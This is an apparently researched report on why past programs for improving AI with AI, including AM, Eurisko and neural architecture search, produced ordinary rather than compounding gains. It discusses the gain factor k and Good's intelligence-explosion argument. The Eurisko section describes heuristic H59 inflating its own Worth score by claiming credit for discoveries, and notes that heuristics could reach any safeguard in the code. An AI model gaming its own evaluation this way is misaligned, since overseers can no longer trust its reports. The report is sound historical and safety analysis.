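# Why past programs for improving AI with AI produced ordinary gains, and what that record says about future acceleration

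## What is a program that improves AI, and what would acceleration look like?

A self-improvement program is a computer program built to find changes that improve artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The idea dates back at least to the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the meeting that gave AI its name. John McCarthy and his co-authors listed self-improvement among seven aspects of the problem to study, and guessed that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) quotes that passage and then tallies half a century of attempts, all of which stalled early.

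The best-known early attempt is Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's 1980s program, which searched for new heuristics (rules of thumb), including heuristics for finding heuristics. Later programs took on narrower jobs. Neural architecture search looks for good layouts for a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI. AutoML automates a wider set of choices in building a machine-learning system, such as the model, its settings and how its data is prepared. A learned optimizer is a trained model that replaces the hand-written rule for updating a network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Since 2023, researchers have also built search loops in which a language model, like those behind chatbots, proposes the changes. Many of these programs produced useful results, but nobody has shown that any of them set off compounding progress.

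### The improver and the system it improves

Any program that improves AI involves an improver, which proposes changes and selects among them, and another system, which receives the changes. In a typical architecture search, the improver is a search procedure and the other system might be a network that sorts photographs. The search may produce a much better photograph sorter without getting any better at searching. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, calls this non-recursive optimization, a term he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He reserves "recursive" for software that gets "better at getting better", and in 2015 he knew of no working example.

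In a closed loop, the improvements a system finds also make it better at finding the next ones. According to *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), this requires the system to help modify itself, keep the modification, and use the modified version for the next round of improvement. A chatbot that criticizes and rewrites its own draft may give a better answer, but if it keeps nothing, it starts the next conversation unchanged. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) classes such rewriting as local improvement, and uses "recursive development" only for changes to the procedures that generate and judge later changes.

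According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, not just a single program, as long as the gains of each cycle add to the capacity for the next. The paper also warns that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that such a loop exists.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, uses "loop closure" to mean how far humans have dropped out of the process, which differs from the meaning used here. An architecture search can run unattended for a month and score high on the survey's measure, but if its improver never changes, its loop is still open in this report's sense. A laboratory whose staff use each new model to build a better one has at least partly closed the loop, even though people are involved at every stage.

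The relevant record consists of programs built to find better AI methods, whose results could in principle have helped the next search. We don't require a working closed loop, because that would leave almost nothing to examine. A chess program that learns from its own games doesn't qualify. It gets better at chess, but its learning rule stays the same and it finds no method that anyone could use to build AI. Buying more computers doesn't qualify either. Yampolskiy points out that extra memory makes a system faster without making it better at improving itself, whereas engineering a faster type of memory would qualify.

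### Good's argument

People expected more than ordinary gains from such programs largely because of an argument from 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that later quotations often leave out.

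Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, set a lower requirement than Good did. In a 1966 passage that Yampolskiy reprints, Minsky predicted that a rapid evolutionary process would begin as soon as programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement. Eurisko and its successors look disappointing next to that prediction, but they don't directly test Good's, because none of them came anywhere near meeting his definition.

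Even if every machine can design a better one, an intelligence explosion does not necessarily follow, because each improvement may be smaller than the last. I. J. Good thought it would follow "unquestionably". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on the premise that would fill this gap, the "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each generation instead improves by half as much as the one before, the machines keep getting better forever, but their total improvement never reaches twice the first step.

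### Levels, rates and the gain factor

A level gain is a one-time improvement that leaves the later rate of progress unchanged. For example, suppose human researchers raise the score of AI systems by 10 points every year. A program then finds improvements worth 12.5 points and nothing more. The field moves 15 months ahead of schedule and stays 15 months ahead, still gaining 10 points a year.

Now suppose the program is a tool that speeds up the researchers themselves, so the field moves at 12 points a year from then on instead of 10. This is worth far more in the long run, because the lead widens by 2 points every year. But the gains still don't compound, since the rate rises once and then stays at 12. In a feedback regime, AI's contribution to AI research keeps raising the rate, perhaps from 10 points a year to 12, then 15, then 19, because each year's systems do more of the next year's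 research, or do it better.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the same mechanism recursive improvement, in which AI helps with its own research and development and the improved AI can then help more. This definition doesn't require full automation. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sets a stricter standard, under which an AI system must be able to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic writes that AI has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable. It also reports that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. That is a large change in one input to research, but by itself it is consistent with any of the three cases above.

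Computing speeds doubled at a fairly steady pace for decades, which is explosive growth in raw numbers but a straight line if one counts doublings. On the second scale, growth accelerates only if the doubling time shrinks. Yudkowsky gives a deliberately naive example in which human researchers double computing speed every 18 months. If those researchers ran on the computers they were designing, and so thought faster as the machines sped up, the second doubling would take 9 months, the third 4.5, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. He uses the example to argue that a trend produced by researchers of constant speed should not continue unchanged once the researchers speed up, and does not offer it as a forecast.

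The gain factor, k, is the size of the next round's improvement divided by the size of this round's. Improvements shrink from round to round if k is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The letter comes from nuclear physics, by way of a 2008 blog debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson that was later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In a reactor, k is the average number of neutrons from one splitting uranium atom that go on to split another. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, they pulled out a control rod in stages. At each stage before the last, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. At the last stage, k reached 1.0006. The count would have levelled off again at 0.9994, but instead it doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down.

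For a self-improvement program the arithmetic runs as follows. Let the first round gain 10 points and let k be 0.2. The second round adds 2 points, the third 0.4, the fourth 0.08. For any k below 1 the total approaches

$$10 + 10k + 10k^2 + \dots = \frac{10}{1-k}$$

which for k = 0.2 comes to 12.5 points however long the loop runs. With k = 1.1 the second round adds 11 points and the third 12.1. Ten rounds total about 159 points, and the sum keeps growing.

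| Gain factor k | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 | none |
| 1.1 | 33.1 | 159.4 | none |

After three rounds, a loop with k = 0.9 and a loop with k = 1.1 differ by only 6 points, which noisy measurements could easily hide, but a program with k = 0.2 is recognizable almost at once.

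k describes research less exactly than it describes uranium, because uranium atoms are all alike and discoveries vary. Yudkowsky concedes in his exchange with Hanson that nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code over and over, so k for research can only be an average over unlike things. It may also start high and fall as the easy discoveries run out. Nor does k account for how long each round takes. If each round gains 10 percent more than the last but takes 20 percent longer, k is 1.1, but progress per year still falls.

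A big first gain is also weak evidence about k. Hanson's test case in that debate was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better computer tools. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Yudkowsky's explanation was that a computer might give its user a 10 percent advantage on some problems while people still had to do most of the work of improving computers, so k stayed below 1. Hanson objected that 10 percent was absurdly low for a modern office worker compared with one using the tools of 1950. Yudkowsky replied that he cared only about improvement that goes back into making better tools, and that office work didn't qualify. That reply seems right as a matter of definition, because a program can be enormously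 useful to other people without helping whoever improves it.

### A compiler that compiles itself

An optimizing compiler is the simplest example of a program applied to itself. A compiler translates source code, which people write, into machine code. An optimizing compiler also makes the machine code run faster without changing what the program computes. Since a compiler is a program, its author can write it in the language it translates and then run it on its own source code.

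The first pass produces a faster compiler, but it applies the same optimizations in the same places as the old one. When it compiles its own source code again, it finishes sooner and produces the same code, so the second gain is zero, and so is k. The improver here is the set of optimization rules. Running a program on itself does not guarantee further gains, because it can do what the first pass did here, which was to make those rules run faster without adding or improving any.

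Yudkowsky himself raised an exception. If a compiler searches for optimizations until its time runs out, and normally runs out before it has tried everything, then a faster compiler will find more. Suppose the first pass makes it 20 percent faster and (unrealistically, as he notes) extra searching yields proportional gains. Later passes then bring the total speed-up to 24 percent, then 24.8, approaching a ceiling of 25. The successive gains are 20, 4 and 0.8 points, so k is 0.2. Yampolskiy suggests a similar pattern, with perhaps 20 percent on the first pass, 3 percent on the second, and nothing left after a few more. Both sets of figures are illustrations, not measurements, but they show that a loop can close, strictly speaking, and still produce only a level gain.

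### Reading the record

Forecasters take the outside view when they predict a case from the record of similar cases instead of from a model of how it works. The cases they choose as similar are the reference class. Yudkowsky gives an example from experimental psychology. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they ask when they finished last year than if they think through this year's plans in detail.

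On the outside view, the next self-improvement program will level off because the earlier ones did. By 2007, many AI researchers believed something like this, and they called the hope that a program would keep improving itself the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall agreed that many particular programs had levelled off, but doubted that this showed all possible ones would.

The remaining questions are why the gains were ordinary, even in a program like Eurisko that could rewrite some of its own heuristics, and what this implies for a future in which AI systems do the AI research. The answer to the second depends on the first, because the record is good evidence about the future only if whatever kept k low in the old programs is still present in the new ones.

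## How did AM and Eurisko work, and why did they stall?

Eurisko grew out of AM, a program that Douglas Lenat completed in 1976 for his doctorate at Stanford University. AM invented concepts in elementary mathematics and guessed how they were related. It is a borderline case for this report because it produced mathematics, not AI methods. AM did well for an hour or two of computing and then did worse and worse. Lenat concluded that it had run out of suitable heuristics, so he built Eurisko to discover new ones.

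### How AM found its concepts

AM stored each concept as a frame, a record with named slots. The frame for prime numbers had slots for definitions, examples, generalizations, conjectures and Worth, a numerical rating of how useful the concept was. According to Lenat's thesis on the program (1976), AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, and most of their slots were blank. It had no concept of number and no notion of proof.

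The definition slot held a short test written in LISP, a programming language with roots in mathematical logic. The test returned "true" for examples of the concept and "false" for everything else. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the later program, gives the test for a "set of sets", which checks that an object is a set whose members are all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" in that code produces a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible mathematical idea. AM got many of its concepts from small changes like this.

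About 240 heuristics determined which changes the program tried. Each had a condition and an action, and the action could fill in a slot, create a concept or propose a task. One heuristic proposed generalizing any concept that had very few examples. Another proposed examining the inverse of any interesting operation. Lenat required himself to write heuristics that were useful in many situations, since he considered it cheating to include one that could guide the program in only a single situation.

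Proposed tasks went onto an agenda, a ranked list with entries such as "fill in examples of sets". Every task came with reasons, and every reason had a rating R. Apart from scaling, AM ranked the tasks by

$$\sqrt{R_1^2 + R_2^2 + \dots}\;\times\;(0.2\,W_{\text{action}} + 0.3\,W_{\text{slot}} + 0.5\,W_{\text{concept}})$$

where each W is a Worth. Extra reasons helped, but less than proportionally: two reasons rated 100 counted as 141, not 200. AM took the top task, worked on it until its allotment of time or memory ran out, and went on to the next. At a typical moment there were about 4,000 slots it could have tried to fill, and Lenat thought that perhaps six of the possible tasks were reasonable choices.

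### From sets to Goldbach's conjecture

AM developed the concept of number from equality. It tested pairs of sets for equality, found hardly any that were equal, and so generalized the definition. The looser test was true whenever two collections had the same length. A heuristic called CANONIZE then looked for a way to rewrite collections so that any two of the same length would become identical. It found that replacing every element with the same symbol, T, achieved this. Any collection of three things became (T T T), which the user could read as the number 3. AM had this concept by its 44th task.

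AM then found multiplication at task 57. It replaced each element of one collection with a copy of a second collection and removed the inner brackets, so the length of the result was the product of the two lengths. It later reached the same operation in three other ways, including repeated addition, and this coincidence considerably raised the Worth of multiplication. AM inverted multiplication to get factoring, which led it to the divisors of a number.

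At task 66, AM looked at extreme cases, starting with numbers that have very few divisors. No number had zero divisors, and only the number 1 had one. AM found 24 numbers with two divisors and 11 with three, and all 11 were perfect squares. At the next task, it found that the square roots of those 11 all had exactly two divisors. This raised AM's interest rating for two-divisor numbers from 100 to 600, and the user told the program to call them primes. By task 80, AM had conjectured that every number above 1 is the product of a unique collection of primes, which is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic.

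AM then treated addition as it had treated multiplication. It listed the ways of writing each number as a sum, found that the list usually included a pair of primes, and collected the numbers for which it did. At task 106 it conjectured, from a small sample, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which had been unproved since 1742. AM predicted that it would be "cute but useless", because the concept of a prime had come from division and the conjecture was about addition. This apparent judgment of taste came from a single rule, which attached a note to each new concept listing the operations that would produce useful conjectures.

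*Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, a 1982 article by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, reports that AM defined about 200 new concepts in an hour-long run and that about half were reasonable mathematics. None was new to mathematicians, but AM drew Lenat's attention to numbers with unusually many divisors, and he found a few new results about them himself.

After that AM got stuck. It found no obvious properties of exponentiation and dropped it, and it never mastered remainders or greatest common divisors, without which little number theory is possible. It also spent time on hopeless ideas, such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that AM had moved on to numbers while its heuristics were still about sets or objects in general, which made them too vague to separate good ideas about numbers from bad ones.

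### How Eurisko treated heuristics as concepts

Lenat reasoned that if AM could discover mathematical concepts, a similar program could discover heuristics. In 1976 he tried the obvious approach, applying AM's heuristics to one another, and by his account the results were repeatedly terrible. It took him about six years to get Eurisko working.

Eurisko represented heuristics in the same way as other concepts, each with a frame with slots, a Worth between 0 and 1,000, and a record of how often it had been useful. Any heuristic that could change concepts could therefore also change heuristics. One heuristic was to look for specialized versions of anything that was sometimes useful but sometimes only took up a lot of time. It fitted its own description, so Eurisko applied it to itself. Lenat and colleagues report that this produced several narrower versions, including a useful one, which was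 to look for *extreme* specializations of things that *usually* took up a lot of time.

Many changes of this kind went wrong, and Eurisko could sometimes learn from the mistake. In one case it tried to generalize a heuristic, H12, by replacing an AND in its conditions with an OR. The new version's conditions were met far more often, but it was never actually relevant. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the error, such as one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. It followed each of these only with some probability, recorded how well they worked, and eventually kept two.

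Eurisko was at least a partly closed loop by the definitions used here. Its heuristics proposed and judged changes, so a better heuristic made the program better at finding further improvements. AM had nothing comparable beyond a few rules about rules.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships and then fights the other players' fleets. Nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. Lenat typed in 146 new concepts describing the rules, the weapons and the kinds of damage, and supplied a conventional starting fleet of 20 big ships.

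Eurisko changed the design, simulated a battle between the old fleet and the new one, and looked for differences that might explain who had won. From these it wrote candidate design rules and checked them against earlier battles. If several rules survived, it built fleets that followed one of them and broke the others, and simulated battles with those too. At first it made changes at random, but the design rules soon began to guide them. One rule, much more general than the rest, was that the right choice for almost any feature of a ship or fleet was nearly the most extreme one allowed.

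The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and armed with many small weapons. Other players brought about 20 very large ships with one huge gun each. In a typical battle, Eurisko's side lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and destroyed 5, which left it ahead by 81 ships to 15. After four more exchanges, the enemy had no ships left. The fleet won the national tournament in July 1981. The organizers changed the rules to remove the loopholes it had exploited, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet whose ships were mostly fast and had no armor. Eurisko's "nearly extreme" rule still worked after the change and quickly led the program to one of the key ships.

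Lenat admitted that these were loopholes in the rules, not discoveries about naval warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first such hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

Lenat credited the win about 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to Eurisko, and added that neither could have won alone. The program used 1,300 hours of computer time, mostly overnight on one or more Xerox machines. Every morning he went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and gave extra reward to those he liked.

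The ship that decided the 1981 final shows what the 60 percent included. It was tiny and so agile that normal weapons could not hit it, which let its owner withdraw and repair the rest of the fleet whenever a battle went badly. The last opponent calculated the likely outcome and surrendered. The design had first appeared by accident, as a lifeboat that survived when the rest of an awful fleet was destroyed. According to the 1982 article, Eurisko had not fully recognized the design's significance, but Lenat noticed it one morning and made sure that the final fleet included one.

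We therefore can't tell from the fleet runs what the gain factor would have been for the program alone. The heuristics it found did improve its later searches, but a person with good judgment also removed the bad ones every day or so. If those had been left in place, they would have produced more bad ones.

### Mathematics and chip design

Eurisko started its work in mathematics with 50 general heuristics that covered most of what AM's 243 had done. Lenat had condensed them himself, working with the mathematician Woody Bledsoe and the AI pioneer Herbert Simon. Eurisko also started with about 200 mathematical concepts. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand more, and 200 of those proved interesting, both by its own measures and on human inspection. Those 200 included 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot.

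That comes to one valuable heuristic every 45 hours. A typical one said that if you are going to use an inverse function even once, it is usually worth searching for a fast way to compute it. Eurisko had learned this from multiplication, which is quick, and its inverse, factoring, which is slow. The advice is good but general, and Lenat wrote that "sadly" the program found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. To calculate k, we would need to know what the next 500 hours produced with the 11 new heuristics in place, and Lenat doesn't give that figure.

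Lenat suggested that elementary mathematics might be so thoroughly explored that little was left for a program to find. This would explain why Eurisko found nothing new to mathematicians. It is a weaker explanation for the missing heuristics, because a field studied for centuries has plenty of good ones to rediscover. He also suspected the rigid, traditional way he had organized the program's mathematical knowledge.

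Eurisko did better at chip design. Engineers had just learned to build circuits in several stacked layers of silicon, and nobody yet knew the tricks of designing in three dimensions. Lenat worked on this with William Sutherland and with James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer who could make the devices in his laboratory. Eurisko began by combining regions of semiconductor and electric fields, and it soon came up with the standard transistors and diodes. This didn't impress the team, because these devices had very short descriptions in the language they had given the program.

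They moved to a coarser level, at which a device was a three-dimensional arrangement of equal-sized tiles. Exhaustive search of the arrangements gave few useful designs, though a week-long run found a compact memory circuit. When Eurisko used heuristics to guide the search, one that favored symmetry led almost immediately to a small device that computed NAND and OR at the same time. Gibbons made working copies in April 1982. The project also produced some design heuristics, such as running the wires north–south in one metal layer and east–west in the next. The project took about ten times as many hours as the work on the fleets, and roughly one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting.

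These were real achievements for a program of that period. But rules about wiring didn't help Eurisko find rules about number theory, or find heuristics more quickly. Its best results were better fleets and circuits, and few of them made Eurisko better at finding further improvements, except within the same narrow task.

### Changing its own code

Lenat also described 200 common LISP functions and about half of Eurisko's own functions to the program as concepts, so that it could examine and rewrite them.

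One experiment involved two LISP tests for sameness. EQUAL compares the contents of two objects, while EQ only checks whether they are the same object in memory, which is faster. Eurisko found that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and began substituting one for the other in its own code. This occasionally improved the code, but most of the switches to EQ introduced bugs, because two separate lists with the same contents pass EQUAL but fail EQ. In the process, Eurisko discovered a flaw in Xerox's version of LISP that made EQUAL needlessly slow. It also learned to overwrite some of the basic data that LISP depends on, which destroyed the environment it was running in.

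Eurisko could also revise its control loop, which picked a topic, then a task, then a heuristic. Lenat had represented the loop as a set of concepts so that the program could change it, but he reports that such changes "always resulted in bugs". Representing the loop explicitly therefore did nothing for self-improvement, though it had other benefits, such as better explanations for the user and some protection against endless loops.

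He attributed the difficulty to the way thousands of parts in a large program depend on one another, which makes a random change far more likely to break something than to improve it. Eurisko did succeed in changing functions that he had divided into slots. Each slot held a small piece of code with a known purpose and format, so the program had some guidance on what a sensible change would look like.

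Another problem was how Eurisko judged its heuristics. Each had a Worth score that was supposed to reflect its contributions. One of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly rose to a Worth of 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. After watching it closely, he found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had contributed nothing.

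This was hard to prevent, because heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add there. He eventually set aside a small amount of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. That stopped the cheating, but it also meant that Eurisko could not improve that part of itself. Another heuristic called for deleting all machine-made heuristics as terrible, but by luck it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

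### Why did they stall?

Lenat argued in 1976 that AM stalled because it lacked new heuristics. Eurisko in effect tested this explanation, and its results support him only in part. It found new heuristics that helped in fleet and chip design, where hardly anyone had looked before, but they made little difference in mathematics, AM's own field.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox, came to attribute most of the programs' success and failure to how they represented knowledge. Lenat's 1983 paper gives the detailed argument. He had come to think that AM was exploring short LISP programs rather than mathematics itself. Because LISP was so close to mathematics, a small change to a short definition often produced another useful definition. But as AM built concepts on top of concepts, its definitions grew from two lines to half a page, and small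 changes to them stopped making sense.

The same argument explains why heuristics had been so hard to discover. In the early attempts, a heuristic consisted of two blocks of code, one for its conditions and one for its actions, some more than a page long. Lenat gradually broke these blocks up. For example, many heuristics printed a message when they finished, so he created a slot for final messages and moved that code into it. Over six years, the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old operations for combining and changing code began to produce good heuristics again.

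This explanation is the best supported, since the repair it recommends worked. It also shows that the biggest improvement to Eurisko came from a person, who had spent years redesigning the language in which the program wrote its heuristics. Eurisko did learn to add slots of its own, about one for every seven heuristics it found, but *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) treats a change of representation as needed even less often than a new heuristic. Lenat was less sure of his wider conclusions. He listed the features that suit a field to automatic discovery and used them to explain where his programs had succeeded, but admitted that this was circular, because he had drawn up the list from those same successes.

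Ken Haase, a researcher at MIT, rebuilt Eurisko under the name Cyrano and came to think that representation was only part of the explanation. He thought a discovery program must also be able to use its new concepts in the next round of discovery. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1986) shows how AM failed to meet this requirement with CANONIZE, the heuristic that had taken it from sets to numbers.

CANONIZE could in principle have worked on any relation that sorts things into groups, but it recognized only a few simple changes to lists, such as reordering or replacing their elements. The numbers it created were strings of identical Ts, with no internal structure for it to work on, so AM could not apply CANONIZE to them and repeat the most important step in its history. A later paper also titled *Discovery Systems* (Haase 1987) reports that AM used CANONIZE only once.

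Cyrano's version created the groups as concepts, such as the class of all lists with five elements. A later round could then look for groups among these groups and perhaps arrive at modular arithmetic, in which numbers with the same remainder count as equal. Haase expected this to happen once Cyrano had made more progress, but it had not happened by 1987. His explanation of what was wrong with CANONIZE is convincing, but his solution was still untested. He also thought it would not be enough, because any fixed search method becomes less effective as concepts multiply. He argued that the program would eventually have to improve its search as well, as Eurisko had tried to do.

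By 1987 Lenat had changed his mind again. In a paper with Edward Feigenbaum that year, he wrote that the programs had been limited by their lack of "a massive fraction of consensus reality", meaning the everyday knowledge people take for granted, rather than by computer time or the need for new representations. In 1984 he had already started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and he worked on it for the rest of his life. Common sense would no doubt have spared Eurisko some foolish experiments, but Lenat himself had credited part of its success at Traveller to its *lack* of common sense, which left it with few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like.

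### What did outsiders manage to check?

The changing explanations annoyed some of Lenat's colleagues. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, counted three of them in eleven years and complained that nobody had rigorously tested any of them (Dietterich 1987, *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list). He called AM a successful demonstration but a failure of method, because no follow-up studies had established why it worked.

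Dietterich hypothesized that AM's operations for creating concepts happened to generate a space full of interesting mathematics. If so, the heuristics hardly mattered, since a brute-force search with the same operations would find it with only moderately more work. The LISP code hardly mattered either, because, he said, AM very rarely changed it directly. As evidence, he cited a program by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, that applied a set of operations by brute force and rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and more, without changing the internal code of any concept.

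AM's published trace partly supports him. AM loosened the definition of equality, but it reached factoring by inverting an operation and primes by looking at extreme cases, and neither step depends on how the code is written. Haase also calculated that multiplication was one step from AM's starting concepts and divisors were five, close enough for an exhaustive search to reach them eventually. He thought AM's achievement was picking out primes as interesting once it had reached them.

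Lenat had tried making AM alternate between its top-ranked task and one chosen at random. It took only about twice as long, but no longer seemed like a rational researcher to the person watching. He cited this as evidence that AM's apparent intelligence lay mostly in how it ordered its agenda. One would also expect AM to take twice as long if the random tasks, which took every other turn, achieved nothing. But AM still had all its heuristics, so the experiment can't show how it would have done without them. Eurisko's results suggest that heuristics matter more where good ideas are rarer. Brute force found few useful chips, and in a simulation of biological evolution, Lenat saw almost no progress from random mutations but rapid progress when heuristics guided them.

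Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna had raised a more basic objection in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), that the published accounts left AM's methods too obscure for anyone else to build on. Lenat and Brown answered in the same journal volume that AM had been an experiment whose lessons, chiefly the one about representation, had taken years to emerge. They partly conceded the objection with this answer, because if the heuristics were not the main source of AM's success, then the thesis, which credits them throughout, had misdescribed how the program worked. Haase called the criticism careful and thought it reflected a difference in temperament between theorists and experimenters. But his finding about CANONIZE strengthens the criticism, because a heuristic that AM used only once comes very close to what Lenat had said he would not allow.

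For decades outsiders had little evidence to work with, because Lenat had published his heuristics in English with only samples of the code. He had also tidied the wording of AM's printed output and left out tasks he considered tangential. After his death in 2023, programmers recovered the source code of AM and Eurisko. SAILDART, a public archive of the old Stanford AI laboratory's files, also holds documents from his AM directory, including a draft handbook entry by Lenat (1979), *AM article for AI Handbook*. People can now compare his descriptions of the heuristics with the code and see how general CANONIZE was. Running the programs again with the heuristics switched off, or without anyone deleting the bad ones each morning, would be more informative. No published study is known to have done this, and until one does, the disagreement over why AM and Eurisko stalled remains roughly as Dietterich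 left it in 1987.

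## What did neural architecture search and AutoML gain?

Tom Dietterich suggested that AM's heuristics hardly mattered. Some thirty years later, researchers raised the same doubt about programs that design neural networks, and this time they tested it. They kept the search space, replaced the search method with random choice, and got results almost as good as the original method's.

Neural architecture search and AutoML produced some networks that were better than the best hand-designed ones of their day. But much of the credit belongs to the people who decided which options the software could choose from, and hand design often caught up within a few years.

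### The parts of an architecture search

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Its architecture is the number of layers, the operation each one performs, and how they connect. A neural architecture search (NAS) program chooses the architecture, and ordinary training sets the weights.

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides neural architecture search into three parts. The search space is the set of designs that can be proposed. The search method decides which of them to try. The evaluation method estimates how good a design is, most simply by training it fully and testing it on examples it has not seen.

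People build all three parts, and they usually put a lot of what they already know into the search space. According to *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (2019), researchers typically define that space using knowledge from expert-designed networks.

Most of the early work used two small benchmarks. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, and the score is the percentage that a network misclassifies. Penn Treebank is a collection of English text used to train networks to predict the next word. Its score is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

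### A network that designs networks

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), a Google Brain paper, started the modern wave of NAS research, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023). Zoph and Le reasoned that a network that generates strings can generate architectures, because an architecture can be written as a string of choices.

This network, called the controller, designed convolutional networks, which recognize images by sliding small filters across them. For each layer, it chose a filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64, and which earlier layers to take input from. The filter choices alone allow about 10²⁷ combinations for a 15-layer network.

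The program trained each candidate on 45,000 images and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. It turned the accuracy into a reward R and adjusted the controller's weights θ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_{t-1},\dots,a_1;\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

where m is the number of candidates in a batch, the a's are the T choices that make up one candidate, and b is a running average of earlier accuracies. If a network did better than average, the controller became more likely to make the same choices again. If it did worse, the controller became less likely to.

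The program trained 12,800 candidates, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). This took two weeks according to the 2023 survey, but 28 days according to a later paper by Zoph and others. The search therefore used between 11,200 and 22,400 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one GPU running for a day.

The best network from Zoph and Le's search had an error of 4.47 percent on CIFAR-10. They then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which reduced the error to 3.65 percent. A hand-designed network called DenseNet had reached 3.74 percent, and a refined version, DenseNet-BC, 3.46 percent. Zoph and Le considered the comparison with DenseNet-BC inexact because DenseNet-BC used a size-reducing technique that their network did not. The search, with some human help, had therefore roughly matched the best human designs.

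It did better on Penn Treebank, where the controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit of computation that a language network of that period repeated for every word. The usual choice was the LSTM, which two researchers had designed by hand in 1997. The search tried about 15,000 of some 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells, and the best one reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the previous best network. The new cell also slightly improved a Google translation system without retuning. But it kept part of the LSTM's design, because Zoph and Le had built the LSTM's memory variable into the search space.

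The controller was itself an LSTM. The search had found a cell that beat the LSTM at predicting words, so Zoph and Le could have built the next controller from that cell to try to improve the search itself. They don't report trying this, and the controllers in two well-known follow-ups, NASNet and ENAS, were also LSTMs. A better controller would probably not have helped much, because almost all the computing went into training the candidates. At most, it would have found a good design after somewhat fewer of them.

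### Cells that transfer to larger networks

Running the same search on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, would have taken far too much computation. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues therefore searched on CIFAR-10 for a small building block, which they also called a cell, and stacked many copies of it to make a network for ImageNet.

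Each cell consisted of five blocks. For each block, the controller picked two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and a way to combine the results. The researchers had selected the 13 available operations because they were common in published networks. They also decided how to arrange the cells and how many copies to use.

The search ran on 500 GPUs for four days. The resulting network, NASNet, classified 82.7 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, 1.2 points more than the best published hand-designed network. SENet, a hand-designed network that had not yet been published, had also reached 82.7 percent, but it needed 42.3 billion multiplications and additions per image, compared with 23.8 billion for NASNet. A version of NASNet for phones scored 74.0 percent, compared with 70.9 percent for a hand-designed network that needed a similar amount of computation.

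NASNet's advantage was mostly efficiency. On CIFAR-10, a small NASNet had an error of 3.41 percent, almost the same as DenseNet-BC's 3.46, with about an eighth as many weights. Training the same small network with cutout, which blanks out a random square in each training image, lowered the error to 2.65 percent. Cutout, which two researchers had invented by hand, improved accuracy on this benchmark far more than the search did.

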